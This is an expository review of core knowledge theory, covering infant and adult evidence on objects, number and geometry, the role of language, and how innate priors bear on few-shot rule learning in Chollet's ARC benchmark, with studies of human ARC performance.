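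Spelke keeps the list of inborn concepts short because of what she calls the curse of a compositional mind. Concepts combine, so a mind with more of them has more combinations to search when it learns something new. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Margolis and Laurence reply that a learner with only sensory concepts can also get lost among endless wrong combinations. Adults have far more concepts than infants and still learn. A learner may even need a richer start. For example, someone who could think only about how things are could not form the idea of what might have been.

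Spelke answers that a large stock of concepts would make learning slow, though not impossible, unless something narrows the search, and she thinks that core knowledge and the language of the child's community do this. But she partly accepts the point about possibility. When a rat finds its usual route blocked, it pauses, and its place cells fire in sequences that match several other routes before it chooses one. Similar sequences occur in animals that have not yet moved around. She concludes that the capacity to represent possibilities may be innate, but that it builds on the place system. It would also need ways to simulate routes, search through them, and tell simulated journeys from real ones, none of which is on her list of six core systems.

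## Do adults still use the systems found in infants?

Infants and adults both expect a ball to stop at a wall, but this is weak evidence that they share a system, because adults could have learned about walls in many ways. Psychologists therefore look for shared failures, which they call signature limits, and treat a system as the same in infants and adults if it fails under the same conditions in both.

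How much a match tells us depends on how likely it would be if the two systems were different:

strength of evidence = P(match | same system) / P(match | different systems)

An unusual failure shared by infants and adults is better evidence that they use the same system than a sensible success they share. Suppose that both are surprised when a ball passes through a wall. Nearly any mind that had learned about balls would be, so the match is very likely whether or not they share a system, and it is almost no evidence that they do. Now suppose that both lose track of objects at about the same number. If the probability of this match is 0.9 with a shared system and 0.2 with separate ones (made-up figures), the match multiplies the odds of a shared system by 4.5.

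When infants and adults share a limit of three or four items, the cause could be general attention or memory rather than a core system, so more unusual limits are better evidence. Adults can also hide a limit by counting, talking to themselves or taking their time, so experimenters have to prevent these strategies or use tasks too fast for them.

### Tracking moving objects

In the standard test of adults, identical dots appear on a screen and a few of them flash. All the dots then move, and the viewer must say which ones flashed. Brian Scholl and Zenon Pylyshyn showed in 1999 that people can still follow the dots when they slip gradually behind a barrier and reappear. People do much worse if the dots shrink to nothing and then grow back, even if they are out of sight for just as long. Adults' tracking therefore depends on signs that the object still exists, as the principle of continuity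 would suggest.

Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, describes experiments in which adults also struggled to track shapes that violated cohesion, the principle that objects hold together. Even a single object splitting in two disrupted their record of it. This led researchers to test infants with a cracker that broke in two, and the infants lost track of how much cracker there was. Because the adult result came first and correctly predicted the infants' failure, it is unusually good evidence for a shared system.

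Adults also resemble infants in what they remember about an event. When adults watch one object go into another, they are better at noticing changes that affect whether it will fit than other changes. They have no such advantage when the object goes behind the other. Researchers later found similar effects in infants. Adults see some moving shapes as chasing others, whether they want to or not, and they stop seeing a chase when the pursuer no longer moves in a rational way.

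Scholl concludes that core knowledge may grow out of vision, or may even be the same as the middle stages of vision, which organise a scene into objects. He also lists cases that do not fit. No one has shown that adult vision detects helping and hindering. Language seems to have little effect on adult vision, but words can change how many objects an infant expects. Adults also see things that nobody has found infants to see, such as the shape of an object under a cloth.

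Spelke accepts many of the parallels but argues that vision cannot explain navigation or social life, which depend on lasting memories of unseen places and relationships. The objection is reasonable for places and people. For objects, Scholl's account is simpler, and it would still mean that adults use the infant system when they see, before they start to reason.

### Dots and brain waves

If learning replaced the infant number systems, the replacement should be easy to see in adults, who have used whole numbers for years. Daniel Hyde and Spelke tested this in 2009 by recording electrical activity from the scalps of adults who watched pictures of dots and had no task to do. Each sequence had four pictures with the same number of dots, followed by a fifth with either that number or a different one. Some blocks used one to three dots, and others used 8, 16 or 24.

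| | One to three dots | Eight to 24 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Response as the number of dots grows | Gets larger | Stays the same |
| Response when the number changes | No effect | Reliable effect |

Spelke takes this as evidence that adults still attend to a few dots as individuals and to many dots as one group. Infants showed the same pattern in a 2011 study. This shared pattern is stronger evidence that adults still use the infant systems than a shared ability to tell eight from 16 would be, because someone who simply knew the numbers would have no reason to ignore a change from two dots to three.

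Hyde and Justin Wood then asked whether the approximate system cannot handle small numbers or whether object tracking normally interferes with it. They showed adults one to three dots under conditions that stopped them from attending to each dot. The adults' brains responded to changes in these small numbers as they did to changes in large ones. So the two systems compete, and attention determines which one responds. When Hyde asked participants in the original study what it was about, some guessed dot patterns and few mentioned number.

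Evidence from younger infants is less clear. *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants* (2008) reports brain recordings from three-month-olds who saw a stream of pictures of animal-like objects, in which the number of objects, the kind of object, or both occasionally changed. The results indicated that a single system handles small and large numbers, and that it involves the right parietal lobe, near the top and back of the head. Three-month-olds may take in a few objects as a group more readily than older infants do, which would fit Hyde and Wood's finding about attention. But no one predicted this in advance, and another possibility is that the split between small and large numbers develops after three months.

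Brain scans add some support for continuity in the parietal lobe. *Functional Imaging of Numerical Processing in Adults and 4-y-Old Children* (2006) tested whether activity there is a source of basic number skills or only a result of years of arithmetic. The four-year-olds had little experience with number symbols, but a groove in their parietal lobes responded to changes in the number of items, as it did in adults.

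Estimates of number become more precise with age and schooling, so the number system clearly changes in one respect. The ability to tell two quantities apart still depends on their ratio, but the ratio people need changes. This makes the claim that core systems never change harder to test, because researchers must decide which limits have to match between infants and adults.

### Finding a corner by "guessing"

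Disoriented adults in a rectangular room with one blue wall use both the wall's colour and the room's shape to choose which corner to search, whereas toddlers in a small room use only the shape. When asked why they chose a corner, adults mention the blue wall. In a room with no landmarks, many adults say they guessed among the four corners, but they search only the two that fit the room's shape.

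This is some of the best evidence that adults can use a core system without knowing it. Their reports of guessing were partly accurate, because the two remaining corners look the same and they had to guess between them. But they did not know that they had already ruled out the other two.

Christian Doeller, Neil Burgess and John King found that adults in virtual environments learned locations relative to a boundary with the help of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and locations relative to a landmark with the help of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Only the landmark system is linked to attention to features of the room, which may be why adults can report the blue wall but not the room's shape.

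Words can also prompt adults to use one kind of geometry or the other. Dillon describes an experiment with Yi Lin in which adults watched two connected lines appear on a blank screen. Some heard that these were paths between stops on a journey, and others that they were the edges of an object. All of them then clicked where the next stop or corner would be. Suppose that the lines run from A at (0, 0) to B at (2, 2) and then to C at (4, 0). The two groups' typical answers would be:

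Journey: C + (B − A) = (6, 2)

Object: C − (B − A) = (2, −2)

The first answer continues the zigzag, keeping its distances and directions. The second makes the next side of a parallelogram. When a third group heard only about "points" and "lines" on a "surface", they answered much like the journey group. Dillon takes this to mean that adults use the place system to think about abstract geometry.

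The experiment shows that adults switch easily between two geometries, but it doesn't test for a signature limit. Anyone who knows that objects have closed outlines and that journeys continue could give the same answers. Spelke notes that the words might activate core knowledge directly, or only through ordinary concepts built on it.

### Adults watching impossible events

Brain imaging can show which processes are involved when someone sees an impossible event. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned 49 adults as they watched short videos based on infant experiments. In some, an object passed through another, floated without support or vanished. In others, an agent switched goals or took a needless detour. Each of these videos had a matching version with an expected outcome.

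The researchers compared three explanations for why unexpected events hold attention. If the events are only visually new, early visual areas should respond more to them. If they prompt a general effort to work out what happened, the response should come from "multiple-demand" regions, which become active during many kinds of difficult task. If separate systems for physics and psychology detect the violations, regions specialised for physics or psychology should respond only to violations of their own kind. Participants also did other tasks in the scanner so that the researchers could locate these regions in each person's brain.

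| Region | Usual role | Extra response to physical violations | Extra response to psychological violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | Detecting edges and motion | No | No |
| Multiple-demand regions | Directing attention to a task | Yes | Yes |
| Left supramarginal gyrus | Predicting how objects move | Yes | No |
| Superior temporal sulcus | Following people's actions | Not reliably | Not reliably |

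Adults therefore seem to use both a specialised process for physical surprises and a general one for physical and psychological surprises. The superior temporal sulcus responded more to agents than to objects, but the second experiment found no reliable evidence that it responded differently when an agent behaved oddly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a detour or a change of mind may be too easy to explain to seem surprising.

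The results are less secure than the table makes them look. In the first experiment, with 17 people, a planned whole-brain analysis showed no consistent effect. The researchers found the pattern by looking at particular regions afterwards, then registered their predictions and confirmed the main ones with 32 new people. The effects also faded quickly, so the main analysis used only the first half of the second experiment. According to the study's Bayes factor, the data in that experiment were only about twice as likely with a specialised physical response as without one. For one of the two multiple-demand regions, the Bayes factor favoured no effect of surprise, even though the effect was significant by the usual test.

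The study also does not identify a signature limit. It scanned only adults, and adults who had learned physics from scratch would also find these events surprising. Other studies found activity in similar parietal areas when infants aged five to seven months saw an object move discontinuously, but nobody has run the full comparison in infants.

### What language adds

Adults can think "left of the blue wall" or "three shoes", which Spelke believes no single core system can represent. In her view, language lets people combine the systems. A word such as "duck" can stand for a solid moving body and a particular form at once. One piece of evidence comes from nine-month-olds, who usually fail to infer that there are two objects when two different toys appear one at a time from behind a screen. They succeeded when a speaker said "Look, a truck" and "Look, a duck", but not when the speaker called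 both "a toy".

In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tested whether adults need language to combine colour with shape. Adults turned around with their eyes closed in a rectangular room with one blue wall, then looked for a hidden object. Some had to repeat a recorded passage aloud as they heard it during the task, and they went to the correct corner and the opposite one about equally often, like toddlers and rats. Others clapped along to a rhythm and used the blue wall as usual. People who were repeating speech could still notice and remember the colour in a separate test, so the difficulty seemed to be in combining it with the room's shape.

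Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe challenged this interpretation in 2008. They reproduced the effect only when people did not know in advance what the task would require. With explicit instructions, people used the blue wall even while repeating speech. A spatial task without words interfered at least as much as repeating speech did, and neither task stopped people from using the wall in a larger room. Valeria Sovrano and colleagues reported in 2002 that fish, which have no language, can also combine a blue wall with the shape of a tank.

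These results rule out the claim that combining colour and shape requires language, though language might still make the combination faster or more dependable. Spelke also cites studies in which some adults who use emerging sign languages had a limited command of spatial relationships. But these adults, like those in the studies of exact number, differ from other adults in more than language.

Carey thinks the problem is deeper than combining core systems. In her view, these systems represent things in an image-like format. A mental picture of three syllables can show that the first and last match, but it has no symbol for "same", "not" or "all". Language has such symbols, and rules for combining them into statements that can be true or false. Carey therefore counts the capacity for language as a seventh core system, unique to humans.

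Her evidence includes the finding that infants can learn that all the syllables in a sequence are the same, but only in sequences of up to four syllables. After hearing sequences of five or six, they do not react to one whose last syllable differs. If they had the rule "all the same", the length of the sequence would not matter.

A second example concerns matching cards. Animals and young children can learn to match a card of identical pictures with another such card, and a card of varied pictures with another varied one. They seem to do so by how much variety they see, which researchers measure as entropy:

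H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of pictures of kind *i*. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. A card with fifteen identical pictures and one odd one has an entropy of about 0.34. A learner using variety would therefore group it with the identical cards, while a person using the rule "all the same or not all the same" would group it with the varied ones. People start using rules of this kind at about age four.

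Carey reports that hardly any two-year-olds understand "same" as a relation, although many of them say the word. Fewer than half of three-year-olds understand it, but about 80% of four-year-olds do. Similar proportions of three- and four-year-olds can follow the card-matching rule when it is stated in words. This fits the idea that learning the word gives children the concept, but children who are generally more advanced might do better at both.

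Spelke rejects a sharp division between picture-like and language-like formats. A physics engine produces a picture-like simulation, but its program consists of language-like instructions. A planned route has separate steps, like the words in a sentence, but is imagined as a single journey. Her reply shows that core systems may have parts that resemble language, but not that an infant could use those parts to state a rule about "all" or "not", the ability Carey says is missing.

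In *Core knowledge and its role in explaining uniquely human cognition*, Schulz (2024) argues that an explanation of human thought must also include general learning abilities and any other abilities that evolved only in humans. Spelke replies that children find pictures, maps and graphs harder to master than speech, unless someone explains them in words.

### Can people revise the core principles?

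Adults and preschoolers revised basic principles after seeing a few counterexamples, such as balls going through walls or agents taking needlessly long routes. This challenges the idea that the infant systems persist, because experience should not be able to rewrite a system that does. The physical principles were harder to shift. People applied the exception to fewer new objects and tried to explain it away, for instance by suggesting a gap behind the screen, whereas they readily accepted that a character might just like jumping.

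The researchers concluded from these experiments that the systems for objects and number work like perception, and that those for agents and social beings are closer to ordinary belief. They point out that one-year-olds and children over four expect agents to take efficient routes but three-year-olds do not, which would be unexpected if the system worked the same way throughout life.

Spelke replies that only explicit beliefs may have changed, since the experiments asked people questions in words. This is possible, but the same reply could be used to dismiss any evidence of revision. The researchers suggest testing it by keeping people mentally busy while they make their predictions. If people go back to expecting walls to stop balls, the old principle is still there. The gap at age three needs a different explanation. Perhaps the tasks for three-year-olds demand something beyond the core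 system.

### From automatic systems to deliberate reasoning

Core knowledge is unconscious, so someone working out a rule cannot consult the object system. The system could still influence their reasoning through what they see, such as which marks look like one object, or through hunches like the one that leads adults to the right corners. It could also have shaped the words and concepts they reason with.

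Some evidence links core systems to deliberate thought. Parietal regions that respond to dots are also active when professional mathematicians judge statements from advanced mathematics, but not when they judge statements from other fields. Damage to these regions impairs mental arithmetic. However, two tasks can activate the same area without using the same system. In Liu and colleagues' study, the parietal regions for attention and for physical prediction largely overlapped across the group, but they were distinct in each person's brain.

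Spelke thinks core knowledge in infants and animals probably depends on structures below the cortex, whereas most of the brain evidence from adults comes from the cortex. If she is right, the adult evidence may show what the cortex does with a core system's output.

To show that adults reason with these systems, researchers would need to find the systems' signature limits in adult reasoning. For example, rules about individual objects might become much harder to use when they involve more than three or four objects. Adults could get around that limit by counting or making notes, so its absence would not rule out a role for the infant system.

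## How could such priors let a person learn a rule from a few examples?

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a person who settles on one needs some other reason to prefer it. Some researchers think this preference comes partly from core knowledge.

### Three rules for one puzzle

In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave adults a set of 75 coloured-grid puzzles called CogARC. Each puzzle has two to six examples showing a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every connected group of fewer than three tiles of the same colour turns green, and everything else stays the same.

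The grids below are a smaller, made-up puzzle with the same rule. B is a blue tile, Y is a yellow tile, and a dot is an empty square.

```
Example 1      Example 2      New grid

B B . . .      . . . . Y      . Y Y Y .
. . . Y Y      . B . . .      . . . . .
. . . Y .      . B B . .      B . . B .
Y . . . .      . . . . B      . . . . .
```

In Example 1, the two blue tiles and the single yellow tile turn green. In Example 2, the single yellow tile and the single blue tile turn green. The groups of three do not change. At least three rules fit both examples perfectly:

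- Counting rule: turn a group green if it has fewer than three tiles.
- Position rule: turn a tile green if it is in the top or bottom row.
- Column rule: turn a group green if its leftmost tile is in an odd-numbered column.

These rules give different answers for the new grid. Under the counting rule, the two blue tiles turn green. Under the position rule, the three yellow tiles do, and under the column rule, only the blue tile on the left does.

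To choose between them, a learner can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood, the probability of the examples if that rule is true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all the rules gives the posteriors, the rules' probabilities after the learner has seen the examples. Because each rule here specifies exactly which tiles change, its likelihood is 1 if it gets every tile right and 0 otherwise.

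Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, see the same examples. Anna tends to think about objects and how big they are. Ben has just solved several puzzles about the borders of grids. Both also consider a fourth rule, that blue tiles turn green.

| Rule | Likelihood | Anna's prior | Anna's posterior | Ben's prior | Ben's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue tiles turn green | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
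| Counting rule | 1 | 45% | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| Position rule | 1 | 4% | 8% | 40% | 80% |
| Column rule | 1 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The examples rule out the idea about blue tiles. They double the probability of each of the other rules, so they don't change how those rules compare. Anna still thinks the counting rule is about 11 times as likely as the position rule, as she did before she saw the examples. Ben reasons just as correctly from the same evidence but ends up 80% sure of the wrong rule, because he started with different priors.

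An example in which a single tile in the second row and fourth column turned green would correct Ben, because it would rule out both the position rule and the column rule. Other rules would still fit the examples, including some that nobody takes seriously, such as one that follows the counting rule only in grids less than six squares wide.

Likelihoods can also fall between 0 and 1. If a coin toss decided whether each group turned green, the probability of these exact results for the six groups would be 1 in 64. A learner would need to find the coin-toss explanation 64 times as plausible as the counting rule beforehand to think the two equally likely afterwards.

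### Learning without assumptions

A learner who tries to avoid bias by treating every conceivable rule as equally likely cannot generalize from the examples to a new grid. For every rule that fits the examples and turns the left-hand blue tile green, another fits them equally well and leaves that tile alone. The new grid has three groups, and each one either changes or stays the same, so the learner is left with eight equally likely answers. A hundred more examples would not help unless they included the new grid itself.

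According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method does better than chance on cases it has not seen, when averaged over all possible rules. The AI researcher François Chollet concludes that learning from data requires making assumptions about it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that people's inborn priors give them their ability to generalise rather than limiting it.

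The theorem does not determine which assumptions a learner needs. A domain-general learner could favour the counting rule over one that applies only to narrow grids simply by preferring simple rules. Core knowledge theorists have to show that people favour certain rules because of how they represent objects, number and so on.

Such priors could help by supplying the concepts a person uses to state rules. Someone who sees the new grid as three objects can say "if an object has fewer than three tiles, make it green". Someone who sees only 20 separate squares has to describe how to check each square's neighbours for the same colour, then their neighbours, and so on. Suppose the rule has four parts when stated in terms of objects and 12 when stated in terms of squares, and each part halves its prior probability. The prior is then 1/16 for the first person and 1/4,096 for the second, which is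 256 times lower. Both people prefer simple rules to the same degree, but different rules are simple for them. A system for representing objects could therefore act as a prior without containing any beliefs about puzzles.

### The design of ARC

Ahn and colleagues took their puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019 to compare the intelligence of people and machines. Of its 1,000 puzzles, developers can use 400 to prepare, another 400 form a public test, and Chollet kept 200 private so that nobody could prepare for them. He made most of the puzzles by hand, because a solver could do well on computer-generated puzzles just by working out how the program made them.

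Each puzzle has an average of 3.3 examples and usually one new grid to solve. A grid can be 1 to 30 squares high and 1 to 30 wide, and each square is one of ten colours, including black for empty squares. The solver has to choose the size of the answer and fill in every square. In the original design, the solver has three attempts, and every square must be correct.

A solver cannot succeed by guessing. The largest grid has 900 squares, so there are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour it, and Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, point out that only one of them earns credit. In ordinary IQ tests of this type, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, people choose from a few given answers. But a solver who thinks in rules has far fewer answers to consider than the size of the grid suggests. The made-up puzzle has 20 squares and 10²⁰ possible answers, but the counting,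 position and column rules lead to only three. The difficult part is thinking of sensible rules and choosing between them.

### Why only four priors?

Chollet restricted the knowledge that solvers need because a test score depends on what someone already knows as well as on how well they learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it. A chess program may play well only because its developers built in the knowledge or gave it an enormous amount of practice. Chollet writes that developers can increase a system's skill in this way without making it any better at handling something new.

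He therefore wanted a test that required only knowledge people are born with, and he wanted to list that knowledge in full. This excluded language, learned symbols such as arrows, concepts such as *cat*, and any game people may have practised. He took the list from core knowledge theory. The four priors concern objects, goals, numbers, and basic geometry and topology (properties such as being inside or outside something).

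Chollet recognises two other kinds of inborn prior. Reflexes, such as a newborn's grasp, are too closely tied to the human body to matter for the comparison. Assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that things consist of parts within parts, matter a great deal, but he regards them as intelligence itself, so the test should measure them while holding knowledge constant. He accepts that the boundary is not sharp, and that the brain's navigation system could count as either knowledge or a way of learning. The same is true of seeing a grid as a set of objects. If this is knowledge, a fair test should let every solver have it, but if it is a way of learning, a solver without it is less intelligent by Chollet's standard.

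### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks. In outline, a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks of:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what would have worked on the examples. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

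Chollet measures priors by the length of computer programs. Let H(solution) be the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H(solution | start) the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when it can also use everything in the system's starting state. Then:

priors = [H(solution) − H(solution | start)] / H(solution)

One measure of a system's priors for a task is the share of the solution that its starting state already supplies. Suppose a solution takes 200 bits to write from scratch but only 50 bits for a system that already has concepts such as *object* and *fewer than*. That system's priors are (200 − 50) / 200 = 0.75. A system that already stored the solution would score close to 1, and one with no relevant knowledge would score 0. Knowledge that does not help with the task hardly affects the score.

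This measure differs from a Bayesian prior, which gives a probability to every rule, but the two are related because a rule with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to pick out. In the made-up puzzle, the counting rule takes 1.2 bits for Anna and 3.5 bits for Ben. If picking it out from scratch would take 20 bits, Anna's priors score 0.94 and Ben's score 0.83. Ben scores highly even though he would choose the wrong rule, because the measure reflects how much relevant information he starts with and ignores how much probability he gives to other rules.

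The formula also can't be applied exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The fairness of the test therefore depends on the list of four priors.

### Start-up software

Chollet's argument requires the priors to be inborn, or nearly so, because he wants every person to bring the same knowledge to the test, but adults could learn from a few examples even if their priors were not inborn. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue that people learn quickly because they have "start-up software", abilities that appear early in development. They focus on intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects persist and are solid, and intuitive psychology, such as the expectation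 that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently.

One example is Frostbite, an old video game set among ice floes, fish and birds. After a few minutes, people could play it better than the neural networks of the time did after almost a thousand hours. Someone new to the game already expects the things on the screen to behave like objects. If the newcomer watches an expert steer away from the birds, they can use intuitive psychology to infer that the expert wants to avoid the birds and that the birds are dangerous, without having to touch one.

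A reviewer objected that this comparison was unfair because the network started from nothing, while the person had years of experience with similar problems. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people never start from scratch and a theory of human learning has to explain what they start with.

Lake and colleagues take no position on whether the start-up software is inborn or learned. They focus on early abilities because people have these before they try to learn a video game, and because later learning is more likely to build on abilities that appear earlier. The Bayesian argument doesn't require an answer either, since it concerns whatever prior a person has when the puzzle appears. Evolution, infancy and school could all have contributed to that prior, so the argument can't show that an adult's priors come from core knowledge.

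Start-up software is only part of the explanation. Lake and colleagues also think that people learn how to learn, and that they build new ideas by combining old ones. The counting rule, for example, requires combining the idea of an object with the idea of "fewer than three."

### Chollet's list and Spelke's theory

The four priors in ARC closely match the four kinds of early knowledge that Spelke (1994) described (physics, psychology, number and geometry) and the four main systems in Spelke and Kinzler's later version, though the match is weaker in the details.

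| Prior | What a solver needs in ARC | Closest evidence from infancy and early childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Seeing groups of squares as things that persist behind other things and affect each other on contact | Cohesion, continuity and contact, mostly shown with moving objects |
| Goals | Seeing a change as a process with an aim, such as a line that takes an efficient route round obstacles | Expecting agents to take efficient routes to their goals |
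| Numbers | Counting, sorting, comparing, adding and subtracting quantities up to about ten | Tracking about three individuals and estimating larger sets |
| Geometry and topology | Lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside | Reorienting by the distances and directions of walls; noticing relative lengths |

In some ARC puzzles, an object is a set of squares that touch, and in others it is a set of squares of the same colour. Young infants divide a scene into objects mostly by movement and make little use of colour, but nothing moves in ARC. Touching squares are closer to an infant's idea of an object than squares of the same colour, because infants expect a connected body to stay connected. But Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, note that a solver may have to use context even to recognise what counts as an object. They describe the core knowledge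 that ARC requires as "enormously open-ended", which is difficult to reconcile with a short list of principles.

The contact prior fits better. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. An infant who expects objects to affect each other only on contact might find it natural for the red shape to stop there.

**Numbers.** Chollet includes "natural numbers and elementary arithmetic" among the innate assumptions, although he describes them as representations of small numbers. Spelke disagrees that natural numbers are innate. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, Spelke (2017) sets out three principles that define them:

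- Unit: the smallest difference between two numbers is one.
- Succession: adding one again and again produces all the numbers.
- Exact equality: two sets have the same number if their members can be paired off with none left over.

Elizabeth Spelke argues that young children's first representations of number do not capture succession or exact equality, and that children grasp these principles only by learning a language. On her account, every culture can have natural numbers because every culture has language, but each child still has to learn them.

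Chollet's wording is closer to a rival theory by Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel, who think that natural numbers are innate. In its favour, people use natural numbers in nearly every known culture, and children understand them before they go to school. Spelke grants that children's slow learning of number words does not refute the theory, because children might already have the concepts and struggle only to match words to them. She had also written in *Natural Number and Natural Geometry* (2011) that the two core systems for number capture the primary information in the positive integers. She and Chollet therefore differ less than the word "innate" suggests, but the difference matters for the ARC puzzles, because their quantities go up to about ten and a solver who has to tell seven squares from eight needs more than either core system provides.

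Even "fewer than three" is complicated, because a solver has to treat the same tiles as one thing to recolour and as several things to count. The object system follows separate objects, but the tiles in a connected group are parts of one object. Ahn and colleagues classify this puzzle as needing both objects and numbers. Spelke thinks that people need language to combine core systems productively, so in her view an infant with both systems still could not form the rule.

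The geometrical ideas in ARC include symmetry, rotation, enlarging and shrinking, drawing lines, connecting points, and telling the inside of a shape from the outside. The best evidence for early geometry, however, comes from toddlers and animals using walls to find their bearings. Spelke reports that the brain's system for places becomes active only when people or animals plan and carry out their own journeys, not when something else moves them. This system may not respond to a grid on a screen, although adults who heard about points and lines in an earlier experiment did treat them much like stops on a journey.

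The form system, which represents the shapes of things, is a more likely source of these ideas, but it has the weakest evidence of the systems. The Mundurucu, with little or no schooling, did well on many geometrical ideas but had trouble with transformations such as reflections. Since many ARC puzzles involve symmetry, this part of the list may depend heavily on what people learn from pictures, patterns and lessons.

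**Goals and social beings.** ARC has no moving characters and no passage of time. A solver can still think of some grids as the beginning and end of an action, but Chollet says the prior about goals may not be strictly necessary. Moskvichev and colleagues read him as assuming only the priors about objects, number and geometry.

Chollet's list leaves out social beings. Spelke and Kinzler had tentatively suggested a fifth system for social partners, and Chollet mentions social intuition elsewhere as a possible inborn prior. Leaving it out does little harm to ARC, since no puzzle requires an understanding of social relationships, but it means that success on ARC can't be evidence about the whole of core knowledge.

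### How much of ARC is infant knowledge?

Three people sorted the 75 ARC puzzles in CogARC by the main kind of knowledge each one needed. They put 31 under geometry and pattern, 20 under objects, 15 under numbers and nine under goals. Ahn and colleagues chose the puzzles for variety and used only those where the grid stays the same size, so the proportions in the whole of ARC may differ. Geometry and pattern, the largest category in CogARC, is also where ARC goes furthest beyond what researchers have found in infants.

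Moskvichev and colleagues identified 16 concepts as central to ARC puzzles, including *inside and outside*, *copy*, *order*, *center*, and *same and different*. Some are close to what infants know about objects and places. But Susan Carey's evidence suggests that most children don't understand "same" as a relation until about four, so a puzzle that depends on whether two halves of a grid are the same may need an idea that infants lack.

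Solvers also need to know some conventions that are not on Chollet's list. One grid turns into the other, the same rule applies to every pair, and the rule should be fairly simple. Moskvichev and colleagues use black for background or empty squares in their own ARC-style puzzles, which they say follows human convention. Adults who have seen diagrams and quizzes take these conventions for granted.

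Core knowledge, in the strict sense of what infants know, covers only part of what ARC requires. It could help a solver see connected shapes, expect them to persist and to stop on contact, and keep track of two or three of them. Exact numbers above three, symmetry, and relations such as "same" probably come later, even if children build them partly from core systems. Chollet lists among ARC's weaknesses that its puzzles may not capture inborn human knowledge correctly, because the nature of that knowledge is an open question.

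The Bayesian argument could still be right despite this mismatch. People need strong priors to solve these puzzles, and most adults have strong expectations about symmetry and counting. But completing a symmetrical pattern as an adult doesn't show that the prior behind the answer was present in infancy. A closer test would compare puzzles that stay within the infant systems, using moving objects instead of still grids and sets of no more than three, with puzzles of similar complexity that go beyond those systems.

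## Do people solving abstract puzzles rely on core knowledge?

Psychologists have looked for signs of core knowledge by giving adults ARC puzzles and recording their answers, mistakes and descriptions of the rules. None of these studies measured core knowledge systems directly, so researchers have had to infer the systems' role from patterns in the responses.

### How well do adults do?

In the study by Ahn and colleagues, the raters who sorted the 75 CogARC puzzles into objects, geometry, number and goals also scored the complexity of each puzzle's rule from 1 to 3. A rule scored higher if it used more core concepts or if its parts depended on each other, as in "turn a group green if it has fewer than three tiles, and otherwise leave it alone".

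In one experiment, 40 people attempted the puzzles with a researcher supervising over a video call. In a larger one, 220 people worked alone online and earned a small bonus for each puzzle they solved. Everyone was between 18 and 35, drew the answers square by square and had up to three attempts at each puzzle. On average, the supervised group solved 89.5% of the puzzles and the online group solved 80.1% of those they completed. The online average excludes 13 people who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

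Online, the share of people who solved a puzzle on the first attempt ranged from 12.3% to 98.4%, depending on the puzzle. In the supervised experiment, puzzles with more complex rules were harder, but difficulty did not differ significantly between the four core categories. Difficulty also correlated with rule complexity online (0.61), but hardly at all with grid size or the number of colours. People therefore seem to have struggled with working out the rule rather than with seeing or drawing the grid.

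The lack of a difference between categories provides little evidence about core knowledge, because we would expect it both if people had equally useful core systems for all four categories and if they solved every puzzle by general reasoning. The comparison was also weak, because only nine puzzles were mainly about goals and many puzzles draw on more than one category.

As the online session went on, people started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. So they probably brought their assumptions to the task instead of learning them from earlier puzzles, although tiredness over two hours could have hidden some learning.

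*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested people on all 800 public ARC puzzles. The study recruited 1,729 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned most of them five random puzzles. Within three attempts, people solved on average 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the public evaluation puzzles. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution. Many participants quit early, so the averages could be anywhere from 73.3% to 77.2% for the training puzzles and from 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation puzzles, depending on how those participants would have done on the rest. LeGris and colleagues stress that such averages describe paid internet workers at a given rate of pay, not human ability in general.

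For ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues wrote ten new puzzles for each of 16 concepts, and 415 adults solved between 83% and 97% of them, depending on the concept. If infant systems made some ideas especially easy, people should do best on the concepts closest to what infants know. Completing a shape and picking out objects are good candidates, but people solved only 85% and 86% of those puzzles, compared with 94% for both copying and finding the centre. These results show no advantage for infant concepts, though the evidence is weak because the puzzles for different concepts were not equally complex.

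### Many people make the same mistake

The best evidence for shared priors comes from wrong answers. Ahn and colleagues counted an error as common if at least five people submitted the same wrong grid on their first attempt, and looked at up to three common errors per puzzle.

One puzzle showed part of a pinwheel, which the solver had to complete by rotating a repeated piece and colouring the new piece red. On the first attempt, 54 people gave the right answer and 71 gave one of three common wrong ones. People guessing at random would almost never give the same answer. In the puzzle about turning groups of fewer than three tiles green, two common errors were to recolour only the blue groups and to recolour only the blue and grey groups. Most people who gave these wrong answers reached them in a short series of edits, as did people who answered correctly, which suggests that they were following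 a rule.

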